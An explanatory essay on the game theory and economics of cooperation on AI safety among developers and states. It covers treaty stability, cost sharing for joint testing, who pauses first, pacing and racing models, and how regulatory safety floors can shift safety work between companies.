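An international treaty must give each state a reason to join and stay. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that treaties without an outside enforcer could do little to improve matters when many countries share a resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) explains why with a simple model of identical countries.

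Each country either cooperates or doesn't. If *z* countries cooperate, the payoffs are

cooperating country = −*c* + *dz*

non-cooperating country = *bz*

Here *c* is the cost of cooperating, *d* is how much each cooperating country adds to the payoff of those that cooperate, and *b* is how much it adds to the payoff of those that don't. The cost is higher than a country's own benefit from cooperating, so no country would cooperate alone. Countries that sign a treaty decide together whether to cooperate, and each country outside it decides for itself. Signatories gain from cooperating once there are more than *c*/*d* of them, and the stable number of signatories is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*.

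In one of Barrett's examples, each of five countries can cooperate at a cost of 4 to itself, which gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. Two countries sign and get 2 each, while the three outsiders get 6 each. No other country joins, because a third signatory would get 5 instead of 6. Neither signatory leaves, because the other would then stop cooperating and both would get nothing. Full cooperation would have given every country 11.

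Raising the cost changes the result.

| | Cost of 4 | Cost of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that sign | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Payoff to each signatory | 2 | 1 |
| Payoff to each outsider | 6 | No outsiders |
| Payoff to each if all cooperate | 11 | 1 |

With a cost of 14, cooperation is barely worthwhile even with all five countries, so it would end if one left. Each country knows this and stays. With a cost of 4, the remaining signatories would continue without the country that left. This is why Barrett concludes that full cooperation among many countries lasts only when they gain little from it. The same pattern appears in the testing programme when its cost rises from $135 million to $165 million.

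Barrett also found that the difficulty lies in getting countries to join an agreement rather than in making them comply. In his model, a threat strong enough to stop a country from leaving is also strong enough to stop it from cheating. This applies only partly to AI, because the model assumes that every country can see what the others do. A developer can hide a training run, so members of an AI agreement would need inspections as well as a reason to stay.

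The result is also limited because the model assumes that states are the same size and that members can't deny benefits to outsiders. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade with non-members, and nearly every country joined. Barrett points out that the Kyoto Protocol had no comparable way to deter free riders. But ozone was also an easier problem, because the benefits of a ban were so large relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country adopted it.

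### Unequal partners in simulations and experiments

Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan study firms with different costs and penalties, unlike Barrett's countries, which are identical. The firms belong to networks in which one firm's failure can spread to its partners, as contaminated food or malware does. Each firm can secure itself and can also pay to screen what it receives from partners that may be unsafe.

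In a hypothetical example, two developers, A and B, exchange software. Each can secure its own systems for $20 million. A would pay another $4 million to screen B's software, and B would pay $6 million to screen A's. Acting separately, they spend $50 million in total. If each can rely on the other's security, they skip the screening and spend $40 million. The Shapley value splits the $10 million saving equally, so A bears $19 million and B bears $21 million. B can achieve this split by paying A $1 million.

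In a larger network, a firm's fair share may depend on firms it has no dealings with. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan therefore asked how often direct partners could produce the Shapley shares by paying each other, using only their own figures. They simulated the costs 1,000 times for each of 50 real alliance networks from the food industry.

When every firm's penalty for a failure came from the same distribution, partners could nearly always do it. When firms close to consumers faced much larger penalties than firms further back, partners could do it in only 34.47 percent of the runs. In 15 of the networks they never could. A firm with a small penalty may secure itself only if several others help to pay, and some of them may not be its partners.

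Inequality is probably only part of the explanation. In a separate set of runs with fairly low penalties for every firm, only 0.79 percent of cases produced Shapley shares in the simple form that partners can arrange between themselves. The arrangement seems to work when every firm has its own strong reason to be secure, and unequal penalties leave some firms without one. For AI, this suggests that a chain of private contracts may not be enough to pay for security at a small supplier that faces little liability but could expose several large developers.

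The simulation results also depend on whether firms can see each other's security. If they can't, each firm assumes that non-members are unsafe, and at least one stable division of costs always exists. If they can, a firm can see that others have protected themselves and benefit without paying, and sometimes no division keeps everyone in. Publishing each developer's safety record may have many advantages, but it can also make free riding easier by showing developers when others are already protected.

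Experiments with people give some reason for optimism. In *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues gave group members unequal sums of money and a fixed target for their joint contributions. If a group missed the target, its members had a 50 percent chance of losing all their remaining money.

Equal contributions can be a problem in such a game. Suppose a group will fail unless each member gives $20. A member with $60 keeps $40 by paying and would keep $30 on average by refusing. A member with $25 keeps $5 by paying but would keep $12.50 on average by refusing. The richer member has more to lose if the group fails, so it may benefit from paying part of the poorer member's share.

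Inequality made groups less likely to reach the target, but communication greatly improved their chances. Successful groups tended to even out the inequality as the game went on, with richer players signalling early that they were willing to redistribute. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a later experiment in which communication also improved outcomes, although it didn't change the behaviour of genuine free riders.

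These players knew the target and the chance of disaster, whereas AI developers know neither, and a developer that doubts the danger has less reason to pay. Still, the experiment by Tavoni and colleagues suggests that Large might benefit from offering a generous contribution early, even though holding out is often the better strategy in bargaining theory.

### Developers and states outside an agreement

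A developer that stays out of a testing programme usually harms the members only by not paying its share. But a developer outside a pacing agreement can defeat the agreement's purpose, and can win customers and staff from the members while they slow down.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) address this problem on a global scale. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². They estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that the next developer might catch up in a couple of years if both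 countries paused without enforcement elsewhere.

Outsiders also cost the members money. In a post defending the proposal, MIRI notes that members would have to monitor even states that turned out to be harmless. Monitoring costs the most at the start, when there are many states to watch and few members to share the work. Small states may hesitate most, since the cost is large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity.

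Suppose there are ten states, and the members equally split the cost of watching outsiders, which is $6 million a year per outsider. Membership is worth $10 million a year to each state, perhaps because it brings access to shared computing.

| Members | Outsiders | Monitoring cost per member |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | $24m |
| 3 | 7 | $14m |
| 4 | 6 | $9m |
| 5 | 5 | $6m |

A state would lose as one of two or three members but gain as one of four, so all ten states could want an agreement and still not start one. MIRI proposes that the United States and China do much of the early monitoring themselves, which would make it cheaper for smaller states to join later. The largest members would then pay the most, as Olson and Zeckhauser would expect. Each new member would also reduce the monitoring bill by $6 million, and some of that saving could fund a side payment to bring that member in.

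The other approach is to penalize countries that stay out. MIRI suggests that members ban imports of AI services from non-member countries, whose developers could otherwise undercut firms that bear safety costs. Members would also deny non-members advanced chips, which might work because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all of the processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that makes the machines that etch the finest circuits. If the United States, China and their close allies all took part, MIRI thinks an outside country would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art chips.

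Denying chips to non-members reserves part of the agreement's benefit for members, so a state loses more by staying out. However, non-members could keep improving their algorithms and so need fewer chips. MIRI acknowledges this risk but expects it to take many years to become decisive. Members must also be willing to give up the chip sales. If a chip-exporting member would rather resume trade than keep up the ban, a state deciding whether to join has little reason to take the ban seriously.

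A voluntary group of companies has weaker means of keeping members from leaving. It can't ban imports, and competition law may prevent its members from jointly refusing to deal with a rival. It could withhold its test results from outsiders, but if those results revealed a flaw that might let an outsider's model cause a disaster, the members would want the outsider to know. They could more easily withhold benefits that don't affect their own safety, such as discounted evaluation services or a safety certificate that customers value.

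## Who goes first

Developers can agree on how to divide a burden and still fail to begin, because one of them has to act first. Suppose Large, Middle and Small have chosen the benefit rule for the joint testing programme, so Large owes $75 million, Middle $45 million and Small $15 million. No court will enforce the agreement, and nobody can recover a payment once the programme has spent it.

If Large pays its $75 million share first, $60 million of the cost remains. Large can't recover what it has paid, so it compares the remaining $60 million with the $100 million that the finished programme is worth to it. It would rather pay the rest than let the programme lapse. Middle and Small can see this, so they keep their money, and Large ends up paying the full $135 million, $35 million more than the programme is worth to it. If Large foresees this, it refuses to start, and the three lose the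 $45 million joint gain they had already agreed how to divide.

Economists call this a hold-up problem. One party commits something it can't take back, and the others then have less reason to keep their side of the deal. The refund scheme described earlier solves this when the burden is money, but other burdens can't be refunded. A developer that stops training for six weeks can't recover the time if its rivals carry on.

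### Paying in instalments

Small instalments seem to limit how much the first party to pay can lose. Suppose the three developers pay in 15 rounds, with Large paying $5 million, Middle $3 million and Small $1 million in each. If Middle stops paying, Large can stop too.

The protection doesn't last long. After four rounds the developers have paid $36 million and $99 million remains. Large would now rather pay the $99 million alone than lose a programme worth $100 million, so Middle and Small can stop paying. Large would then have spent $119 million in all. In *Joint Projects without Commitment* (1991), Anat Admati and Motty Perry studied two partners who take turns adding to a project that is worth nothing until it is finished. When the partners couldn't get their contributions back, they left some projects unfinished that were worth more than they cost.

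Instalments work better when each one buys something useful by itself. Suppose the programme consists of 15 separate sets of tests, each costing $9 million and worth about $6.7 million to Large, $4 million to Middle and $1.3 million to Small. The others could still exploit Large once by withholding their shares, because after paying its $5 million Large would pay the remaining $4 million to finish the set. But Large would lose only about $2.3 million and would have no reason to begin the next set alone. Developers could likewise slow down for two weeks at a time, checking on each other before continuing.

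Changing the order of payment also helps. If Middle and Small pay their $60 million first, Large has a good reason to pay the remaining $75 million, because the finished programme is worth $100 million to it. Middle and Small take some risk, because finishing the programme would be worth $80 million to the two of them together, so Large could delay in the hope that they would cover the rest themselves.

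### When going first is an advantage

Large was at a disadvantage because it could pay a second time. If each developer could contribute only once, and everyone knew it, the first to pay would be in the best position. Large would know that Small would pay up to $20 million, and Middle up to $60 million, rather than lose the programme. It could therefore pay $55 million and leave the remaining $80 million to them.

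| Order, if each pays only once | Large pays | Middle pays | Small pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, Middle, Small | $55m | $60m | $20m |
| Middle, Large, Small | $100m | $15m | $20m |
| Small, Middle, Large | $100m | $35m | $0 |

In each order, the last developer to pay gains nothing, and the first pays the least it can without stopping the programme. Large pays $55 million if the others believe that its first payment is final, and $135 million if they don't.

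Hal Varian examined this advantage in *Sequential Contributions to Public Goods* (1994) and found that parties who contribute in turn supply less of a shared good than parties who contribute at the same time. To see why, suppose that in the earlier example of two allies buying defence at $9 million a unit, Little Atlantis values each unit at 90 percent of what Big Atlantis does, instead of half. When they choose at the same time, Big Atlantis buys 11 units and Little Atlantis buys none. If Big Atlantis can first commit to buying none, Little Atlantis pays for all the defence but buys only 10 units. Varian also found that if two parties bid for the right to go first, the one that values the shared good less wins.

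A safety agreement can therefore suffer if the developer that goes first can't limit its commitment, because the others exploit it, but also if it can, because it then leaves too much of the cost to them.

### Waiting contests and matching promises

If every party hopes another will act, all of them may wait. Suppose a safety test costs $10 million and either Large or Middle could buy it alone. The test is worth $30 million to Large and $20 million to Middle, and each discounts the future at 10 percent a year. Each would gain by paying now, but would gain more if the other paid.

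In one equilibrium, both keep waiting and each may give in at any moment. The chance that Middle gives in must be just high enough to make Large willing to wait:

Middle's yearly rate of giving in = discount rate × (Large's benefit − cost) / cost

This comes to 20 percent a year for Middle and 10 percent for Large, so the average wait is 1/0.3 years, or three years and four months. On average, neither developer does better than if it had paid on the first day, because the delay uses up everything they hoped to save. In another equilibrium, everyone expects Large to pay, and it does so at once. A shared expectation about who should act can therefore be valuable even if it is unfair. In *Dragon-Slaying and Ballroom Dancing*, Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff (1984) considered parties that know only their own costs. The party with the lowest cost acts, but only after a delay.

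A matching promise changes what a party gains by acting. Suppose that when one of two developers slows for a month, it loses $10 million, and each of them saves $6 million in expected accident losses. A developer that slows alone has a net loss of $4 million. If the other has promised to match it, both slow for a month, and the first developer saves $12 million instead of $6 million, for a net gain of $2 million.

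In Varian's version, each party announces how much it will add to every dollar the other contributes. The parties then provide the efficient amount, and each pays in proportion to the benefit it gets from an extra unit, as Olson and Zeckhauser recommended for allies. But the promises have to be binding. In the slowdown example, once the first developer has slowed down for its month, the other saves $4 million by breaking its word. Short steps help too, since a developer whose rival hasn't matched one month can refuse to give a second.

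### When the leader slows and the follower catches up

Pacing adds another difficulty, because developers start from different positions and can change speed at any time. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses how fast its capability grows, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The level of capability that society can handle safely also rises, at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

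A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing in the model, so a firm slows down only to avoid disaster.

Under the pacing strategy, a firm's actions depend on its position. Two firms that are tied race until they reach the safety level, then advance no faster than it does. If they are slightly above it, both pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, they race because waiting would take too long. When one firm is behind, it races until it catches up with the leader, and the leader chooses how far to go before stopping to wait.

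The leader therefore takes on the burden first, and may lose its whole lead before the follower gives up anything. It accepts this only if it values the prospect of a safe shared future more than its lead.

Whether that is true depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger by an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the safety level would be as valuable as it is under the actual risk. Two cutoffs divide the values of this hazard into three regions.

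| Effective hazard | What can last as an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing by both firms in all circumstances |

At the lower cutoff, the extra profit growth from both firms racing equals the danger. Below it, both firms would rather race together than pace together. The upper cutoff is the level of danger needed to make a firm slow down when its rival will race regardless. It is higher because the firm gains profit at rate α from its own progress. Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing alone.

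Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader starts exactly at the safety level and the follower 0.1 units behind. If the leader slows to half speed and the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The table gives each firm's total payoff per unit of its own initial profit. The two figures with four decimal places come from the paper, and the rest follow from its formulas.

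| What happens | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 0.3448 | 0.345 |
| Leader slows, then both race | 0.3396 | 0.428 |
| Leader slows, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |

By slowing, the leader loses 1.5 percent of its profit if the follower keeps racing and gains about 7 percent if the follower slows too. The follower gains 24 percent in the first case and 36 percent in the second. A follower's praise for the leader's restraint is therefore weak evidence that the follower will slow, because it benefits either way. If both slow, the follower's gain in this example is more than three times the leader's in absolute terms, even though the leader's initial profit is about 35 percent higher.

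Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains from a short slowdown even if its rival never joins in, because the time without danger is worth more than the ground it loses. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a similar claim about actual developers in August 2026. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes him as arguing that the situation had become so dangerous that it was no longer a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting. Irving thought that if one developer stopped, others would find it easier to stop. He added that this conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is. Mowshowitz didn't yet agree, but said he was much less confident than two weeks earlier.

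A developer can't look up its effective hazard, so two developers with the same information may judge themselves to be in different regions. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of disaster. If the firms also cared about harm to the public, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### Progress that rivals can't see

A leader that slows first also needs to know what its rival is doing. In an extension of the model, a firm's progress becomes visible only after a fixed lag, when it deploys a new AI model. During that lag, the firm can race in secret while its rival paces. By the time the rival notices, the firm has built a lead equal to the lag multiplied by (1 − *g*). If *g* is one half, a six-month lag gives the firm a lead equal to three months of racing.

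At low hazard, joint pacing cannot last, however short the lag. When the hazard is high enough, it can last with any lag. In part of the middle region, it lasts only if the lag is no longer than a certain maximum. For a constant hazard of 0.9, with the other figures as above, the formulas give a maximum of about 0.61 units of time, roughly three times as long as the follower took to draw level. The agreement relies on the threat that both firms will race once anyone discovers a breach, and this threat matters less to a firm that has already secured a lasting lead.

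Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators. This gives developers a practical reason to admit evaluators before anyone slows down. Evaluators cost little compared with a pause, and their reports can show the developer that pauses first whether others have followed.

### The frontrunner and the laggard

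In that model the follower eventually has a chance to join, but a government may fear that its rival will use the pause to win outright. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this situation with two states that each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. The paper assumes that a state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a state that pauses causes none. But racing improves a state's chance of beating a rival that pauses.

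A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. Depending on *C* and the size of the lead, the model produces four outcomes:

- *Preemption*: both states race, because each fears its rival's victory more than a catastrophe.
- *Trust*: each state will pause if the other does, but each will race if the other races.
- *Subversion*: the frontrunner pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.
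- *Safe harmony*: both states pause.

The paper's formulas show how a lead changes the result. The table assumes that the loser gets nothing and that there is little uncertainty about which state would win. If both states make the same choice, a frontrunner with a clear lead has an 88 percent chance of winning.

| Outcome | Level race | Clear lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
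| Both race or both pause (trust) | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Only the frontrunner pauses | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

Evenly matched developers that consider a catastrophe five times as bad as a victory is good (*C* = 5) could remain stuck in a race, though both would prefer to pause. With a clear frontrunner, both would pause at the same *C*. The frontrunner doesn't need to be sure that the laggard will pause, since it will probably win even if it takes precautions, and the laggard sees too little chance of winning to justify the danger. When *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, only the frontrunner pauses. Building trust would not help in that range, because the laggard prefers to race even when it knows that the frontrunner has paused. The laggard would need a side payment or the threat of a penalty to pause.

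In both papers, the leader slows first, but for different lengths of time. Fudenberg and Koh's follower also slows once it has caught up, whereas Roussel and colleagues' game between states ends after one choice. They recognise that a game with several moves would be more realistic, and that many smaller contests within each country, such as elections, could push governments towards decisions that don't serve the country's long-term interest.

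### What one developer's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much safer everyone becomes when a single developer holds back, which neither previous model does. It considers three equal laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. The laboratories pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research.

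When the three race, each spends 50 percent, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, each spends 0.06 percent, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6 percent.

The difference arises because a laboratory that delays gives up part of its chance at the prize and gets only part of the credit for the reduced risk. Gan expresses this as a hurdle, the reduction in cumulative hazard that one more month of delay must bring before a laboratory accepts it. Under a common rule the hurdle is simply the discount rate *r*, 0.25 percent a month. For a racing laboratory it is

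*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a laboratory's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three laboratories, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent, or 33 times as high. Most of it comes from competition for the prize.

The next table shows what happens when one laboratory commits to less research and the other two adjust. Gan reports the research shares and risks. The restrained laboratory's chance of winning the prize, which starts at 33 percent, is calculated from the paper's formulas.

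| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Its chance of the prize | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three adopt its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 6% |

A laboratory that alone goes as far as the common rule would require lowers the risk by 18 points and gives up nearly all its chance of winning. Gan estimates that this reduction is 27 percent of what the same rule achieves when it binds everyone. An 18-point reduction would still be enormous if the figures were right, but the restrained laboratory bears most of the commercial cost while its rivals share the prize.

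A promise by all three to adopt the common share wouldn't last in this model, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan likewise expects the White House Accord not to slow the race, because it requires audits but leaves each company free to choose its speed. Nobody would have to go first, however, if all three published their capability findings at once. No laboratory could then get ahead, and in the model all three would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan acknowledges that real publication comes with delays, leaves some research private and reaches foreign rivals.

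Rivals don't always slow down when one laboratory does. Gan finds that a small cut by one laboratory makes the others speed up if the prize is small enough compared with what each laboratory would keep anyway. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a more hopeful model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which competitors should slow down if one firm convincingly commits to a slower and safer course, and all of them can end up better off. In both models, the commitment must be believable, but they differ on whether rivals will reliably follow.

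The papers by Fudenberg and Koh and by Gan are working papers, and Roussel and colleagues state that theirs has not been peer reviewed. Gan took the 18 months and 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, where they are assumptions, and he chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend exactly 50 percent on research. His model therefore calculates how a common rule would change an assumed race, and doesn't predict the race itself. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75, the rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, and the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 points to 21. The 15 percent in the model of two states is also an assumption, based loosely on surveys of researchers.

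### An experiment on falling behind

If the leader slows first, the follower feels less pressure to catch up by taking risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, provide some evidence on whether this matters. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both chose between Safe development, which moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, and the two companies split the points if they tied.

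Unsafe choices created a private risk. The experiment used maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything it had earned in the task. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The predictions the researchers registered before collecting data failed. People did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The findings about the race come from later, exploratory analysis.

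The clearest finding is that people tended to copy their opponents. When a player had just chosen Safe and the two were level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 80 to 90 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence that being ahead or behind affected choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26 percent in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048), but the effect was not statistically significant in another (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds of another Unsafe choice rose slightly with their lead.

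The copying supports a cautious version of Irving's view, that one developer's restraint can make restraint easier for others. But each player in the experiment risked only their own earnings, while developers also put one another and the public at risk. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people behave when they know a rival's recklessness could ruin them too.

### Who slowed down in 2026

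Several developers once promised to stop alone if they had to. US Senator Bernie Sanders reminded three companies of these promises in an August letter, reproduced by thezvi. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment if it could not keep up with its safety procedures. Meta and OpenAI had made similar promises in 2025 about models that reached a critical level of risk.

Anthropic had changed its policy by the time Sanders wrote. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the version adopted in February dropped the promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Under this policy, the duty to go first falls on a developer that is well ahead, much as in the models. The policy also gives every developer in a close race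 a reason to wait, and the developers may disagree about who is ahead.

Even so, both companies slowed down later in the year without a binding agreement. After the attack on Hugging Face, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to racing drivers under a caution flag, but noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down. According to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September and later said that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But OpenAI had just had serious incidents, so its pause is weak evidence of whether a developer would slow down only to encourage others.

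Anthropic's decision in November is a better test. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) gives the delay as at least six weeks and quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as saying that no safety incident had caused it. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and related work, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

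Amodei said that the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. In Gan's model, by contrast, if one of three evenly matched laboratories arrives six weeks late, its chance of winning the prize falls only from 33 to about 31 percent. A developer might well accept that loss on its own, but not the loss that the common rule would impose on it.

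The delay may also have cost Anthropic less than it seems. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement. A broker recommended the shares and an index provider added them that day too, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. The article also cites Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that slowing down suits the laboratories because each new model costs more to build.

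OpenAI answered within hours, but it proposed adjustable limits on superintelligence rather than a delay of its own. Anthropic's September promise on embedded evaluators, which Altman matched, was easier to copy. A developer can let evaluators in without stopping training, and the one that goes first is only slightly worse off if its rival takes two months to follow, as OpenAI did.

Matching a slowdown is harder to do and harder to check. OpenAI proposed tracking capability by how accurately a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate this differently, so their results are difficult to compare. Competition law is another obstacle. A company may delay its own model, but UA.News notes that an agreement between rivals to slow down together could look like a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether it would be legal.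 A developer may therefore face less legal risk if it slows down alone than if it first gets its rivals to promise to do the same, even though that promise is what would make slowing down worthwhile.

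## Who finally pays: thresholds, suppliers and customers

A developer that agrees to pay $73 million for joint testing may not bear the full cost. It can raise its prices, get better terms from its business partners, or leave some of the safety work to companies that build on its models. Economists use the word incidence for who finally bears a cost, which may not be the party that a law or agreement charges.

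The most familiar way for a developer to pass on a safety cost is to raise its prices. Suppose, with invented figures, that Large is the only seller of a certain kind of model. Each unit costs $20 to supply, and at a price of *p* dollars customers buy 100 − *p* million units a year. Large's most profitable price is $60, at which it sells 40 million units and makes a profit of $1.6 billion. Then a safety rule adds $10 to the cost of every unit, perhaps because a monitor has to check each answer. The most profitable price rises to $65, so customers bear half of the extra cost per unit. Large's sales fall to 35 million units and its profit to about $1.23 billion.

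The rule reduces Large's profit by $375 million a year. If Large owed the same sum as a flat annual fee, it would still charge $60, because a fee that doesn't depend on sales doesn't change which price is most profitable. Large's owners would bear the whole fee, unless it drove the company out of the market. A fixed share of a testing bill works the same way. A levy of 10 percent of revenue depends on sales and would raise the price to about $61.

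Competition also affects how much of a safeguard's cost a developer can pass on to customers. If one developer adopts an expensive safeguard alone and raises its price, customers can switch to a rival. If a common rule imposes the same cost per unit on every developer, and competition has already pushed prices close to cost, prices rise by nearly the full amount. A developer that would refuse to adopt a safeguard alone might therefore support a rule requiring it of everyone, and customers would pay for most of it.

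### A safety floor that makes products less safe

Safety work can also move from one company to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model to a particular use. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either company or both. The companies then bargain over how to share the revenue, after which the developer does its safety work and the specialist adds to it.

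In the simplest version, revenue depends only on the safety of the finished product. The developer brings the model to safety level *x*, and the specialist raises it to *y*. If each unit of safety earns one unit of revenue and the companies split the revenue equally, their gains are

developer's gain = *y*/2 − *x*²

specialist's gain = *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, each additional unit of which costs more than the last. Without a floor, each company stops when a little more work would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

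Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. The developer can now stop its own safety work, knowing that the specialist has to make up the difference. The developer loses 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs. The specialist does all the safety work and barely breaks even, and the product is slightly less safe than before.

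| Legal floor | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

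The paper solves the cases with no floor and with two floors, and the other rows follow from its formulas if the revenue split stays equal. For the 0.49 floor, the paper instead assumes that the companies choose the split that maximises their combined gain. Safety still falls to 0.49, but the developer takes about 88 percent of the revenue and the specialist gains nothing. Simulations with Nash's bargaining rule produced the same reversal.

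Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these cost curves, some floor applied only to the specialist will lower safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. The floor must be below the level of safety the companies would have reached without it, and the developer must gain more by leaving the safety work to the specialist than by continuing its own. With an equal split of revenue, floors between 0.375 and 0.5 meet both conditions. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by stopping its work.

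A strong floor of 1 for the specialist alone doubles the product's safety but leaves the specialist with nothing. If the developer also has to reach 0.5, the product is equally safe and both companies earn more than they would with no regulation.

Neither company has enough reason to do this extra work voluntarily, because each ignores the revenue its safety work earns for the other. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would profit from breaking its promise. Legal floors make both promises believable, so rational companies might ask for them or even pay for them. The paper shows that small, matched increases in both floors benefit both companies under any revenue split that gives each a share.

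In a larger version of the model, the companies also invest in performance. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 games with different floors and revenue splits. Reversals again appeared when the floor was weak and applied mainly to the specialist. The floors that benefited both companies were roughly equally strict for each.

### When customers would do the work anyway

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about weak floors. Tsoy models a market in which one provider sells access to an AI system to several competing firms. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm decides how much safety work to add before it competes for customers. The firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. The provider benefits from safety only because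 firms will pay more for a safer system.

Each firm has a target level of safety and buys whatever the provider hasn't supplied. If the target is 100 units and the provider increases its contribution from 40 to 70, the firm reduces its own from 60 to 30. The provider's extra work saves the firm money but makes its product no safer, unless the provider exceeds the firm's target.

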